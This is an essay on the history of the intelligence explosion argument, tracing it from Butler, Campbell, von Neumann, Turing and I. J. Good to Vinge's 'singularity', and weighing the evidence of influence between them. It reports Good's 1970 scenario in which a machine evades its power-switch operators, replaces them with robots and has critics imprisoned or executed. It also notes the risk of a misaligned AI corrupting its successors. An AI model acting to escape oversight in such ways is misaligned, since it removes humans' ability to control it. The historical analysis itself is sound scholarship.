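# How the Intelligence Explosion Argument Spread from Essays and Fiction into AI Laboratories

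## The argument and the evidence for how it spread

An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design machines better than themselves. The British mathematician I. J. Good named it in a 1965 paper. Since then, the idea has spread through science fiction, mailing lists, philosophy journals and small non-profit institutes, and it now figures in the plans and safety policies of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI system design and build its successor, which they both hope for and fear.

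The argument starts from the premise that machines can come to exceed humans at every intellectual task, including designing machines. Good called such a machine "ultraintelligent"; later writers mostly say "superintelligence". It would be better at designing machines than its human makers, and since they managed to produce it, it ought to manage something better still. The same reasoning then applies to each later machine. Ord points out that Good left this repetition implicit, and writes it out as a chain in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

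A machine could outdo human engineers by producing the same designs faster and more cheaply, so it does not follow that it would produce better ones. Several recent mathematical models track AI's efficiency rather than its intelligence, and Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more exact name for what they describe.

### Possible, fast, dangerous

The claims that the loop is possible, that it would be fast, and that it would be dangerous each need separate evidence, but discussions of the argument often treat them as one claim.

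The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI and each gain also raises the ability to make the next one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes RSI as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the singularity as the supposed end state. Ord uses the term RSI more broadly to include loops in which humans still do nearly all the work and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, RSI has already begun, because AI systems help write the code for new ones, but an explosion need not follow.

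How fast the loop runs depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes to make. Suppose each new machine improves on the last by half as much as the one before did. The improvements never stop, yet together they never add up to more than twice the first. Now suppose that every improvement is the same size but takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into two years, and capability on paper becomes infinite. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and shows that capability cannot run to infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however quickly the improvements themselves grow. (Ord expects real machines to hit some limit first.)

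Evidence that a self-improvement loop works therefore does not show that it will speed up. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) says of current research that even measured gains in a system's ability to improve, over a few generations, do not imply sustained acceleration. Whether improvement would accelerate is also part of the debate over fast and slow "takeoff", the term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

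Ord lists several ways RSI could do harm. It might speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately capable systems, or widen the leader's advantage until the winner takes everything. These risks all depend on RSI being fast. But Ord also mentions that a single AI with aims its makers did not intend could corrupt every system descended from it, which could happen even if RSI were slow. Ord then sets risk aside and studies growth on its own.

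Critics also differ in which claims they dispute. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts their objections into doubts about the growth assumptions, proposed bottlenecks such as computing power, limits on what self-improvement can achieve, and complaints about how people build and present the case for catastrophe. A reader could accept all the complaints about presentation and still expect an intelligence explosion.

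### Citations, archives and memories

The argument is hard to trace because it is so short. Anyone who accepts its premises can quickly work it out without having read Good or anyone else, so its appearance in two writers' work doesn't prove that one took it from the other. Historians have to rely on citations, archives and the recollections of the people involved, all of which can be misleading.

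Citations can understate the influence of a well-known idea, because authors stop giving a reference for it once everybody in their field knows it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured the effect in physics. They ran a statistical model over the full text of papers to find catchphrases that point to one discovery, such as "quantum discord", and counted the papers that used the phrase without citing the work behind it. On average, a founding paper received about as many of these hidden citations as explicit ones (0.98 to 1, a figure they treat as provisional). The 1981 paper on cosmic inflation received 8.8 times as many hidden citations as explicit ones. The more physicists wrote about a topic, the less often they cited its founding paper, and they often cited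 a review, a book or a later application instead.

"Intelligence explosion" is a catchphrase that people can use without citing Good's paper, so a low citation count for the paper would be weak evidence that few people used the phrase. Essays and forum posts cite sources less consistently than physics journals do, so the gap between use and citation is probably wider there.

Reference lists also contain works that the citing author never opened. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how many by tracking misprints. Of the 4,300 citations to a well-known 1973 physics paper, 196 contained a misprint, but only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. An author who repeats someone else's misprint has presumably copied the reference from that person's list. If the 45 authors who first made each misprint had all read the paper, the share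 of citing authors who read it is 45/196, or 23%. After allowing for people who made a new error while copying, Simkin and Roychowdhury put the share at about 20%.

The method has weak spots. A four-digit page number with one wrong digit can be misprinted in only 36 ways, but they count 10,000 and conclude that chance repeats would almost never happen. Chance may therefore explain some of the repeats, though hardly 78 copies of a single error. Their later, fuller treatment, *Theory of citing* (2011), also concedes that nobody can rigorously prove that a person who copied a reference didn't read the paper.

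A reference to a real work can still misreport what it says. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam as saying that John von Neumann called the intelligence explosion a singularity, but the remark Ulam recalled was about technological progress in general. References to works that do not exist have also surged since 2023. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in four large collections of papers. They estimated that 2025 had 146,932 more untraceable references than the rate from before language models spread would predict. When the invented works carried the names of real researchers, those researchers had on average 58% more citations than researchers credited in comparable genuine references. This hardly matters for the decades before 2023, but it may matter for a count of who gets credit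 for the idea of an intelligence explosion today, because the error favours people who are already widely cited.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped AI safety and AI ethics, two fields whose researchers mostly publish separately. They had doubts about citation data, so they used co-authorship instead. Co-authorship is better evidence that people worked together, but it does not capture influence through reading, and much of this history consists of people reading essays and novels by strangers.

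Where archives survive, they are better at showing when contact took place. Hoyle's *Oral History* quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. on why they often disappoint. He said that the typewriter produced more paper but the telephone made it less important, because a statesman with something urgent and secret to communicate makes a call. A conversation over dinner at a conference leaves no more of a record than a phone call does. Companies keep their correspondence private unless a court makes them release it, and then lawyers choose which parts to present.

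Interviews fill some of these gaps. A good precedent is the interview project on the origins of quantum physics that the historian Thomas Kuhn led from 1961 to 1964, as Potters recounts. A historian writing in Distillations, a magazine of the Science History Institute, holds that recorded memories can correct and confirm the written record as well as add to it, though some colleagues trust them less than documents. Morrissey (1965) argued that critics of oral history understate how fragmentary written records are, while its defenders overstate the value of what people recall.

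The spread of an idea is harder to trace in AI because the people who know how it reached a laboratory are mostly the laboratory's founders, investors and rivals. They speak years afterwards, often with a company's reputation or a lawsuit at stake, and a founder tells a better story by crediting a prescient book than a market opportunity. Their testimony is most useful when it includes a date, place or name that somebody can check against a document.

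### Four tests of transmission

Some scholars doubt that anyone can establish influence. The Finnish historian Hyrkkänen, in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, judged it practically impossible to prove. Quentin Skinner, a British historian of political thought, was nearly as skeptical in 1969. To accept that one author influenced another, he required that the later author had studied the earlier one's work, held a genuinely similar doctrine, could not have found that doctrine in anyone else, and could not have arrived at it alone. Carvalho (2023) remarks in *Sur l’influence en histoire des idées* that Skinner gave no example that meets these conditions. Skinner was unsure whether any case could meet the last one.

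Carvalho asks for a source, an effect and a demonstrated link between them, and gives a case with all three. In 1767 Catherine II of Russia issued an instruction for a new code of laws. At least 245 of its 526 articles come from Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws*. Catherine had been reading the book since 1754 and returned to it in 1765 to draft the instruction. That year she wrote to the philosopher d'Alembert that she had pillaged Montesquieu without naming him. Carvalho contrasts this with an old quarrel over the origins of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The German jurist Georg Jellinek traced it to American bills of rights, and Émile Boutmy replied that it came from Rousseau. Both men argued by comparing texts, and later research has found that the Declaration was a compromise among many sources.

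Catherine's case suggests that one thing to look for in the spread of Good's argument is dated evidence of contact, such as a letter, a guest list or a forum post, that places a person's exposure to the idea before their first use of it. Such evidence shows only that the person could have picked up the idea that way.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of a link between two writers when the wording is unusual. Writers who share a peculiar example or a coined term are probably connected, if only through a third text, but two who both describe machines improving themselves may never have heard of each other. A shared mistake is stronger evidence still, because two writers are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Repeated misprints in citations are informative for the same reason. Once a phrase is in common use, sharing it is no longer useful evidence of a link.

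Acknowledgement at the time means a footnote, preface or letter from the years in question, not a tribute written thirty years later. Catherine's confession is good evidence because she made it while she was still working on the text. The absence of an acknowledgement is only weak evidence against influence, because physicists often leave out the reference.

The hardest test is whether the person would probably have reached the idea anyway. This is a weaker form of Skinner's last condition, requiring a judgement of probability rather than proof. Claims of influence are likely to fail it often, because the argument has two premises and people who build computers have reason to think about both. It helps to know how many others reached the idea on their own and what the person believed before encountering the source. Someone who took the idea from a book might otherwise have picked it up from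 a colleague within the year, in which case the book made little difference.

A case can pass these tests without showing what the reader did with the idea. Carvalho prefers the terms "circulation" and "reception" because readers adapt the ideas they take up. Catherine, for example, read Montesquieu to reform Russia, which was not his purpose in writing.

### A timeline from inside the community

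People who work on AI risk have written some of this history themselves. In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser posted *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which includes a timeline of ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, on the discussion forum Less Wrong under the username lukeprog (2012). Muehlhauser was then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of self-improving AI. The timeline runs from an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler to a 1993 paper by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had not appeared "all at once in the minds of a Few Great Men" but "grew and mutated" as they passed from mind to mind.

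The list is a useful record of who published what and when. It pairs Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), in which the superpowers race to build superintelligent computers, with an argument to the same effect that an author named Cade published that year. But *AI Risk & Opportunity* contains no evidence on whether either writer knew of the other. Its dates are publication dates, and Muehlhauser based its "see also" links on similarities between entries.

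Many of the labels were coined after the works they describe. Jack Williamson's 1947 story about over-protective robots is labelled "perverse instantiation", a term from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that had not yet been published. Such labels make the past look like preparation for 2012. In Butler's essay, humans improve the machines, so it describes the danger but not a loop of machines improving themselves.

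The list stops just before the period when, by Muehlhauser's own account, new ideas began to come faster. Many of those ideas appeared on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of futurists. Muehlhauser wrote that the posts from before 1998 were private, but admitted getting the year wrong after a reader found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the archive.

That reader, the cryptographer Wei Dai, had already questioned whether the post was worth the time it took to write. Dai thought that most people on the forum had no strong interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first had an idea did little to show what to do now. Muehlhauser replied the same day that assistants had done most of the work, and gave two reasons for doing it. The search might have turned up a good idea that was new to Muehlhauser, though it did not. An accurate picture of how many people had contributed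 could also reduce hero worship and help predict how often people reach such conclusions independently. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought the post could signal to casual readers that such publications went back many decades. A young field benefits from being able to show this, which is a reason to read its accounts of its own history with some care.

Muehlhauser's point about independent discovery is a good answer to Dai, because how often people reach the argument unaided bears on whether any one book or person mattered. Publication dates alone are not enough to establish how often that happens. The list includes von Neumann (1948 and 1949), Alan Turing (1951) and Good (1959), all within eleven years, but they count as three independent discoverers only if they had not discussed the idea with one another.

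## I. J. Good's 1965 paper and its forerunners

Good and Turing worked together at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War, so they had certainly discussed thinking machines. That alone does not mean Good's argument came from Turing. Several writers had published parts of the argument before 1965, but most did not include the step that makes it an explosion, in which a machine designs a better machine, which then does the same.

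### The forerunners, 1863 to 1951

Samuel Butler was a young Englishman living in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler had read Darwin and thought that humans were breeding their own successors, and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would need humans to feed and mend them, but he still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. He comes closest to the later argument when he remarks that machinery already helps to make machinery, but he does not describe machines repeatedly designing better machines. He thought machines would depend on humans to reproduce until they developed reproductive organs of their own, which he could hardly imagine, and he expected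 human inferiority to arrive only "in the course of ages".

Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), Taylor and Dorin's history of ideas about evolving machines, quotes him as seeing "no limits to the results of accumulated improvements", though humans still made the improvements. In 1879 George Eliot published a dialogue on the same theme, and Butler thought she had copied it from him. Taylor and Dorin think the truth is more complicated. When Eliot's narrator is asked where such ideas come from, he replies that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs".

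Machines that design their own successors appear in American pulp magazines. Taylor and Dorin find them in S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata", which Weird Tales published in 1929. Three years later, Campbell (1932) described the process step by step in *The Last Evolution*. Aliens attack the Earth in 2538, and the machines, which already think for themselves, pool their knowledge in a new kind of brain called F-1. With a hint from a human scientist, F-1 builds a smaller machine, F-2, and wrecks its own generators doing so. F-2 declines to repair F-1 because "my type is better", takes it apart, and builds another machine to command the rest. F-1 took a day to make, and its successors follow almost immediately.

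Campbell therefore described both the loop and the speed 27 years before Good's first full statement. The machines in the story pose no danger to humans. Aliens kill off the humans, and the machines fight to save them. In a later Campbell story, "The Machine" (1935), the builders tell a thinking machine to make better versions of itself. According to Taylor and Dorin, the resulting machine looks after everyone so well that they degenerate, and it finally leaves the planet so that they can learn to manage alone.

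John von Neumann approached the question as a mathematician, in lectures excerpted in Muehlhauser's timeline (posted as lukeprog). In 1948 he argued that simple automata can build only automata simpler than themselves, but that above some minimum level of complication they could reproduce, or "even construct higher entities". In December 1949, at the University of Illinois, he called this threshold a "critical size" and said that above it the building of automata "can become explosive", with each one producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Such a chain of improving successors is most of what Good needed for his argument, but von Neumann described growth in complexity, which is not the same as intelligence. In these passages he was also asking whether such a chain is possible at all, and he gave no view on how long it would take or what would become of people.

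Turing (1951) gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He thought that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage people should expect them to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*, which Turing mentioned by name. This gives a dated link between Turing and Butler, of a kind missing almost everywhere else in this history. Turing's version includes machines quickly surpassing humans and taking control, but they improve by learning and conversation, and none of them designs a successor.

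### Good's versions, 1959 to 1970

Good set out the whole argument in a lecture at an IBM laboratory on 17 December 1958. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and the explosion argument appears in the last two paragraphs. Good argued that once somebody had a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

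Good also expected little warning. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it was near "the critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. In an early argument for a slow takeoff, he therefore attached special importance to simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

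In the 1962 version, an essay called "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", Good argues from cost that a modest machine could lead to a superhuman one. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes it at length in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The hard part, Good wrote, is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a small percentage on top of that would buy "the baby Newton and better". Its makers could then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. The argument depends on the extra cost being that small. Good presumably had in mind that Newton's brain was not much bigger than anyone else's, which is weaker evidence about the price of machines than about brains.

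Each version included a date and a different idea of what might keep people safe. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat includes another passage from the 1962 essay in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention* (2013). The passage is about the overpopulation and unemployment that the machines would cause and would have to help solve.

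| Version | When Good expected the machine | What he relied on for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | In about 20 years, or somewhere between 13 and 30 | Giving machines the aim of serving people |
| 1962 | 1978, for roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten | Machines advising on the problems they create |
| 1965 | More likely than not before 2000 | A machine docile enough to explain how to control it |
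| 1970 | About 1994, give or take ten years | Watching the machines' "motivation", and an association to study the dangers |

Good's predicted date moved back by about a year for every year that passed. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good 1970) expresses the most worry of the four papers. Good had heard people propose keeping a hand on the power switch, and in a passage that lukeprog reprints, he explained how a machine might get round them. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who didn't fear for their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents mocked as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The paper did become known for a while, but for details Good let slip about his secret wartime work with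 Turing.

### What the 1965 paper is about

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) runs to about fifty pages before its references, and its most widely quoted passage comes from a section of about four pages. The paper grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly a year later.

The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good offered little support for this. He wrote that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it brought with it. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might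 be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might instead become redundant. His call for early construction seems inconsistent with his 1959 lecture, where he had wanted to stretch the transition out.

Most of the paper is a theory of the brain. Good reasoned that people have to design the first ultraintelligent machine themselves, so they need to know how thinking works. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles those would use. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that the brain represents a concept by a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that have come to fire together. Good added subassemblies, smaller clusters that several assemblies share. These would record which things tend to occur together, in combinations of up to six or seven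 at a time, and he thought this largely explained why human recall is so good. He also suggested that sleep might replay and consolidate the day's most interesting sequences.

The other large topic is meaning, which Good treated as a way of saving space. A listener who catches a word through background noise remembers the word and forgets the exact sound, and a reader remembers what a passage meant but seldom how it was phrased. An ultraintelligent machine would be so expensive that it would need to save space in the same way, which is why the paper spends so long on semantics. Good's guess about the machine's design has proved much more accurate than his dates. He expected a network of artificial neurons, with millions of units working in parallel, which its instructors would train by reward and punishment much as they would a child.

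Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". From this he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His definition does not justify that certainty, because it compares the machine with any one person, while large, experienced teams build computers. A machine could outdo each member of such a team without outdoing the team as a whole.

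Good cited three works for the claim, all his own: a 1951 review of a book by the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree, the IBM report of 1959, and the 1962 essay. His reference list has 112 entries, 29 of them by Good himself. It does not include Turing, von Neumann, Butler or any work of fiction.

Good did credit science fiction in general, though. He found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside the genre, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He recalled a story, without naming its author or title, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good did not think this would stop the process, because even a selfish machine could keep acquiring new equipment until it had improved itself beyond recognition. Here he moved from machines that build successors to a machine that upgrades itself,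 a distinction that mattered more to later writers than to him.

In these pages Good argues mainly against B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price. Bowden's remark showed him that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion.

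### Where Good could have got it

Good certainly had contact with Turing. Barrat reports that at Bletchley they discussed intelligent machines and an automatic chess player, and played chess and Go together. Their mutual friend Max Newman, the head of their wartime section, also knew about Turing's later views. He was a regular panellist on The '51 Society, the programme on which Turing gave his talk.

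The wording offers no further evidence of a link, since Good's unusual terms are not in Turing's talk and the mechanism is different. Good's references don't credit Turing with the idea, but this is harder to interpret. Good readily credited things people had merely told him. In the 1965 paper he attributes a remark about computers as "rough paper" for mathematicians to a private communication from Newman in 1946, and in the 1959 report he passes on something Norbert Wiener had told him. He would probably have mentioned Turing if he had thought of the explosion as Turing's idea. However, Bletchley's codebreakers were under an oath of secrecy for thirty years, which made wartime conversations awkward to cite. Most likely, talking to Turing helped persuade Good that machines would think, and the step about machine designers came from somewhere else.

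Von Neumann's lectures and Good's 1959 report both use the expression "critical size" and both speak of an explosion. This shared vocabulary is weak evidence that one man took the idea from the other, though at first sight it is better than anything connecting Good with Turing. The 1959 report cites a paper by von Neumann on automata, but for a different point, in a discussion of how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. The Illinois lectures did not come out as a book until 1966, so Good would have had to hear about them from someone. The two men also meant different things by "critical size". For von Neumann it was the complexity at which automata stop producing simpler offspring, while for Good it was roughly the point at which a mechanical brain becomes useful. Both expressions came easily to scientists after Hiroshima, and Turing had compared minds to atomic piles above and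 below critical size in a 1950 paper.

Science fiction has the best claim to be the forerunner of Good's paper, because Good acknowledged it at the time and writers such as Campbell had already published the step that Turing left out. There is no evidence that Good read Campbell, and he may have known the idea only as something science fiction writers say.

Barrat's account starts with neural networks. In a 1996 interview, Good said that studying them had prompted him to write the 1965 essay, and Barrat adds that IBM asked him to evaluate the perceptron in 1960. The printed report shows that Good had already discussed both the perceptron and the intelligence explosion in a December 1958 lecture. Barrat also places the idea's origin in the context of the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedy assassination and the war in Southeast Asia. The missile crisis may have influenced the essay's opening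 sentence about survival, but it cannot explain the argument, which Good had made four years earlier and himself traced to a 1951 book review.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar prediction in Scientific American in 1966, which bears on whether others would have reached the intelligence explosion argument without Good. He expected "a rapid evolutionary process" as soon as people could write programs that really improved themselves. He thought such a machine would also refine its own picture of how it worked, and would begin to show what people call consciousness, intuition and intelligence as it did so.

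Minsky could have read Good's paper, which had come out the year before. In it, Good cited a paper by Minsky and Oliver Selfridge from the proceedings of a London symposium to which Good had also contributed, and he referred readers to Minsky's bibliography for the wider literature on AI. But Minsky's statement uses none of Good's vocabulary, and it describes a program that changes itself, whereas Good's main passage describes one machine designing another. Minsky also held the main premise before 1965. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 1961 that machines might surpass humans in general intelligence "within our lifetime". It seems likely that Minsky would have written much the same thing if Good had never published, though the documents cannot rule out a hint from the 1959 report or from conversation.

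A bolder statement often attributed to Minsky should be discounted. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as predicting that within three to eight years there would be a machine with average human intelligence, which would educate itself to genius level within months. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found other errors in the article, which refers to Alan Turing as "Ronald".

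### The missing condition

In his best-known sentence, Good says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many people who quote the sentence leave out the condition, which makes it sound like a promise.

The quotation site organism.earth puts a full stop after "need ever make" and doesn't mark the omission. A 2017 course page at Roanoke College stops at the same word but marks the cut with an ellipsis. It cites Barrat's book as its source, although Barrat is the most vocal critic of this cut. He says that two of Good's ideas "almost always get left out", the condition and the opening sentence about survival. To make his point, Barrat prints the passage first without its ending and then in full, so anyone could copy the shorter version from his book.

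People have also altered the opening sentence of Good's paper. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival "may depend" on building the machine early, or that the machine might take over and make the human race redundant. His wording is so close to Good's that he must have been drawing on the 1965 paper or something derived from it. His version, which lukeprog reprints, leaves out the docile machine but is gloomier than the original.

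An author who cut Good's mention of the danger from a quotation may still have cared about it. Muehlhauser is the clearest example, because he quoted the same passage by Good twice. His 2012 timeline includes Good's 1959 remark that the explosion could lead to Utopia or extermination, while his 2016 study ends the quotation one sentence earlier. By then he was investigating the risks of advanced AI for a funder, so the cut is not a sign that he had lost interest in the danger. The 2016 page was about forecast dates, and he kept the part of the quotation that contained the forecast.

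*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), is entirely about danger, yet it quotes Good only as far as the intelligence of man being "left far behind" and omits his condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. Conitzer discusses the substance of that condition without mentioning that Good had stated it. Some people at AI companies hope to have AI systems work out how to keep more advanced systems in line with human interests. Conitzer replies that handing over all of this work is "a contradiction in terms", because creating the AI that does it would be the last such work that humans do, and they would have to get it right unaided. Good's condition has the same difficulty, since a machine that docile is already largely under control.

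Conitzer ends the quotation before Good promises any benefit, so readers learn about the explosion but not whether it would be welcome. Ending the quotation at "need ever make" misrepresents Good, whatever the person quoting him believed, because it makes a conditional benefit seem unconditional.

Good still held the idea behind the condition in 1982, when he wondered whether people had to solve the problems of ethics before they could design an ethical machine. He wrote that they might instead build an ultraintelligent machine and ask it for the answers.

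### From "survival" to "extinction"

By the end of the century Good had lost confidence in the outcome. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After Good's death, Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for some thirty years, told Barrat about the biography and gave him a copy.

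In it Good described the opening sentence of the 1965 paper as his words "during the Cold War" and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that people were lemmings and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Barrat, who had previously counted Good among the optimists, calls this a U-turn. The evidence is one unpublished document that one writer made public, but the quoted wording is specific and Barrat explains where he got it. "U-turn" is a little strong, since Good wrote of a suspicion and had already raised extermination in 1959, redundancy in 1965 and a machine that executes its critics in 1970. He did give up the belief that building the machine early was humanity's best chance. His reason was also new. In 1998 he was worried that rival countries would build the machines regardless,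 whereas his earlier texts were about what the machines would want.

Hardly anyone could have known that Good had changed his mind until Barrat's book came out in 2013. Good had died in 2009. Before the book, people who cited him as an authority on the intelligence explosion were relying on a view that he had privately come to doubt. Virginia Tech, Good's university, dates one version of the paper to 2005 in its records, and that version still begins with the old sentence. Reprints usually keep the original text, so this does not mean that he had changed his mind back.

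## Vernor Vinge and the word "singularity"

The word "singularity" and Good's argument have separate origins. After John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

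The passage does not mention thinking machines. Just before it, von Neumann worries that humanity may lose interest in abstract science, and just after it, Ulam turns to von Neumann's sense of humour. Ulam discusses von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata three pages later, in a different context. Von Neumann's 1955 essay for Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, also fits the broader reading. It is about a crisis caused by technological progress in a world that had become "both undersized and underorganized".

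Ulam does not say who used the word "singularity". In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Both terms come from complex analysis, so "singularity" may have been Ulam's own joke. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) also said he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline.

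The attribution became firmer as people repeated it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge quoted the passage and wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which is slightly more than Ulam says. Vinge added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman intellect. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) dropped that distinction and cited Ulam for the claim that von Neumann called "this intelligence explosion" a singularity.

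They cite Vinge's essay in the previous sentence and explain a singularity as a point where our models break, which is close to Vinge's own definition. In effect, they credit von Neumann with Vinge's idea. The mistake is easy to make because von Neumann had lectured in 1949 on automata whose growth "can become explosive", but Ulam does not connect the conversation with those lectures.

Popular histories also disagree about whom to credit. History of Information credits Good in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Its page on Vinge, *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, dates his first article on the subject to January 1993, ten years too late. Singularity Weblog credits von Neumann in *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* and credits Vinge with the modern use of the term in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological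 Singularity*.

### Vinge's stories and the *Omni* column

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", which Analog magazine published in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence with the help of a computer. According to a review on The Alexandrian, the story already contains the whole idea of the singularity in its question of what happens when science creates the first superhuman intellect. Vinge described it more modestly in notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, as an early story about intelligence amplification, his term for using technology to make existing minds more capable.

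Vinge also proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. According to a web page called *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, the editor John W. Campbell told him that he couldn't write it, and nor could anybody else. Campbell's own 1932 story *The Last Evolution*, in which machines design better machines, was one of the earliest versions of Good's loop. The anecdote about Vinge is second-hand and concerns an enhanced person, but it connects him directly with Campbell.

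Vinge's novella *True Names* appeared in 1981, and Marvin Minsky wrote an afterword to it in 1984, so at least one founder of AI research was reading him by then. Vinge told the magazine Locus in 2001 that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He next wrote a column for the January 1983 issue of Omni, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the Locus interview and the key passage of the column.

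In the column, Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. He writes that history will then reach a transition that nobody can see past, which he compares to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. His account in Locus suggests that he did not get the word from Ulam, because he describes finding Ulam's memoir while looking for precursors for his 1993 essay. He gave that account 18 years after the column, but the column supports it, since its comparison comes from physics and differs from Ulam's. "Singularity" is also an ordinary word for a mathematician, so the fact that both men used it is weak evidence that Vinge took it from Ulam.

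In his later novels, Vinge found ways around the difficulty Campbell had raised. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters travel forward in time past the singularity and find the Earth deserted, so the novel doesn't show the event. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) divides the galaxy into zones where the laws of physics allow different levels of intelligence, which leaves room for human characters. In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the singularity never comes because software doesn't keep up with hardware, and engineers search through programs thousands of years old.

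The novels helped spread the idea outside science fiction. Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, had come across it in *Marooned in Realtime*. He introduced Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, a revised version of the 1993 essay, when *Whole Earth Review* printed it that winter.

The word's meaning was already shifting among science fiction writers. In a 1989 story in Analog, Marc Stiegler credited the term to Vinge but defined it as a time "when the rate of change of technology is very great", which is closer to Ulam's version. By 1994 the magazine Science Fiction Eye was mocking people who talked excitedly about the singularity and saw no point in working in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics.

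### What a writer cannot depict

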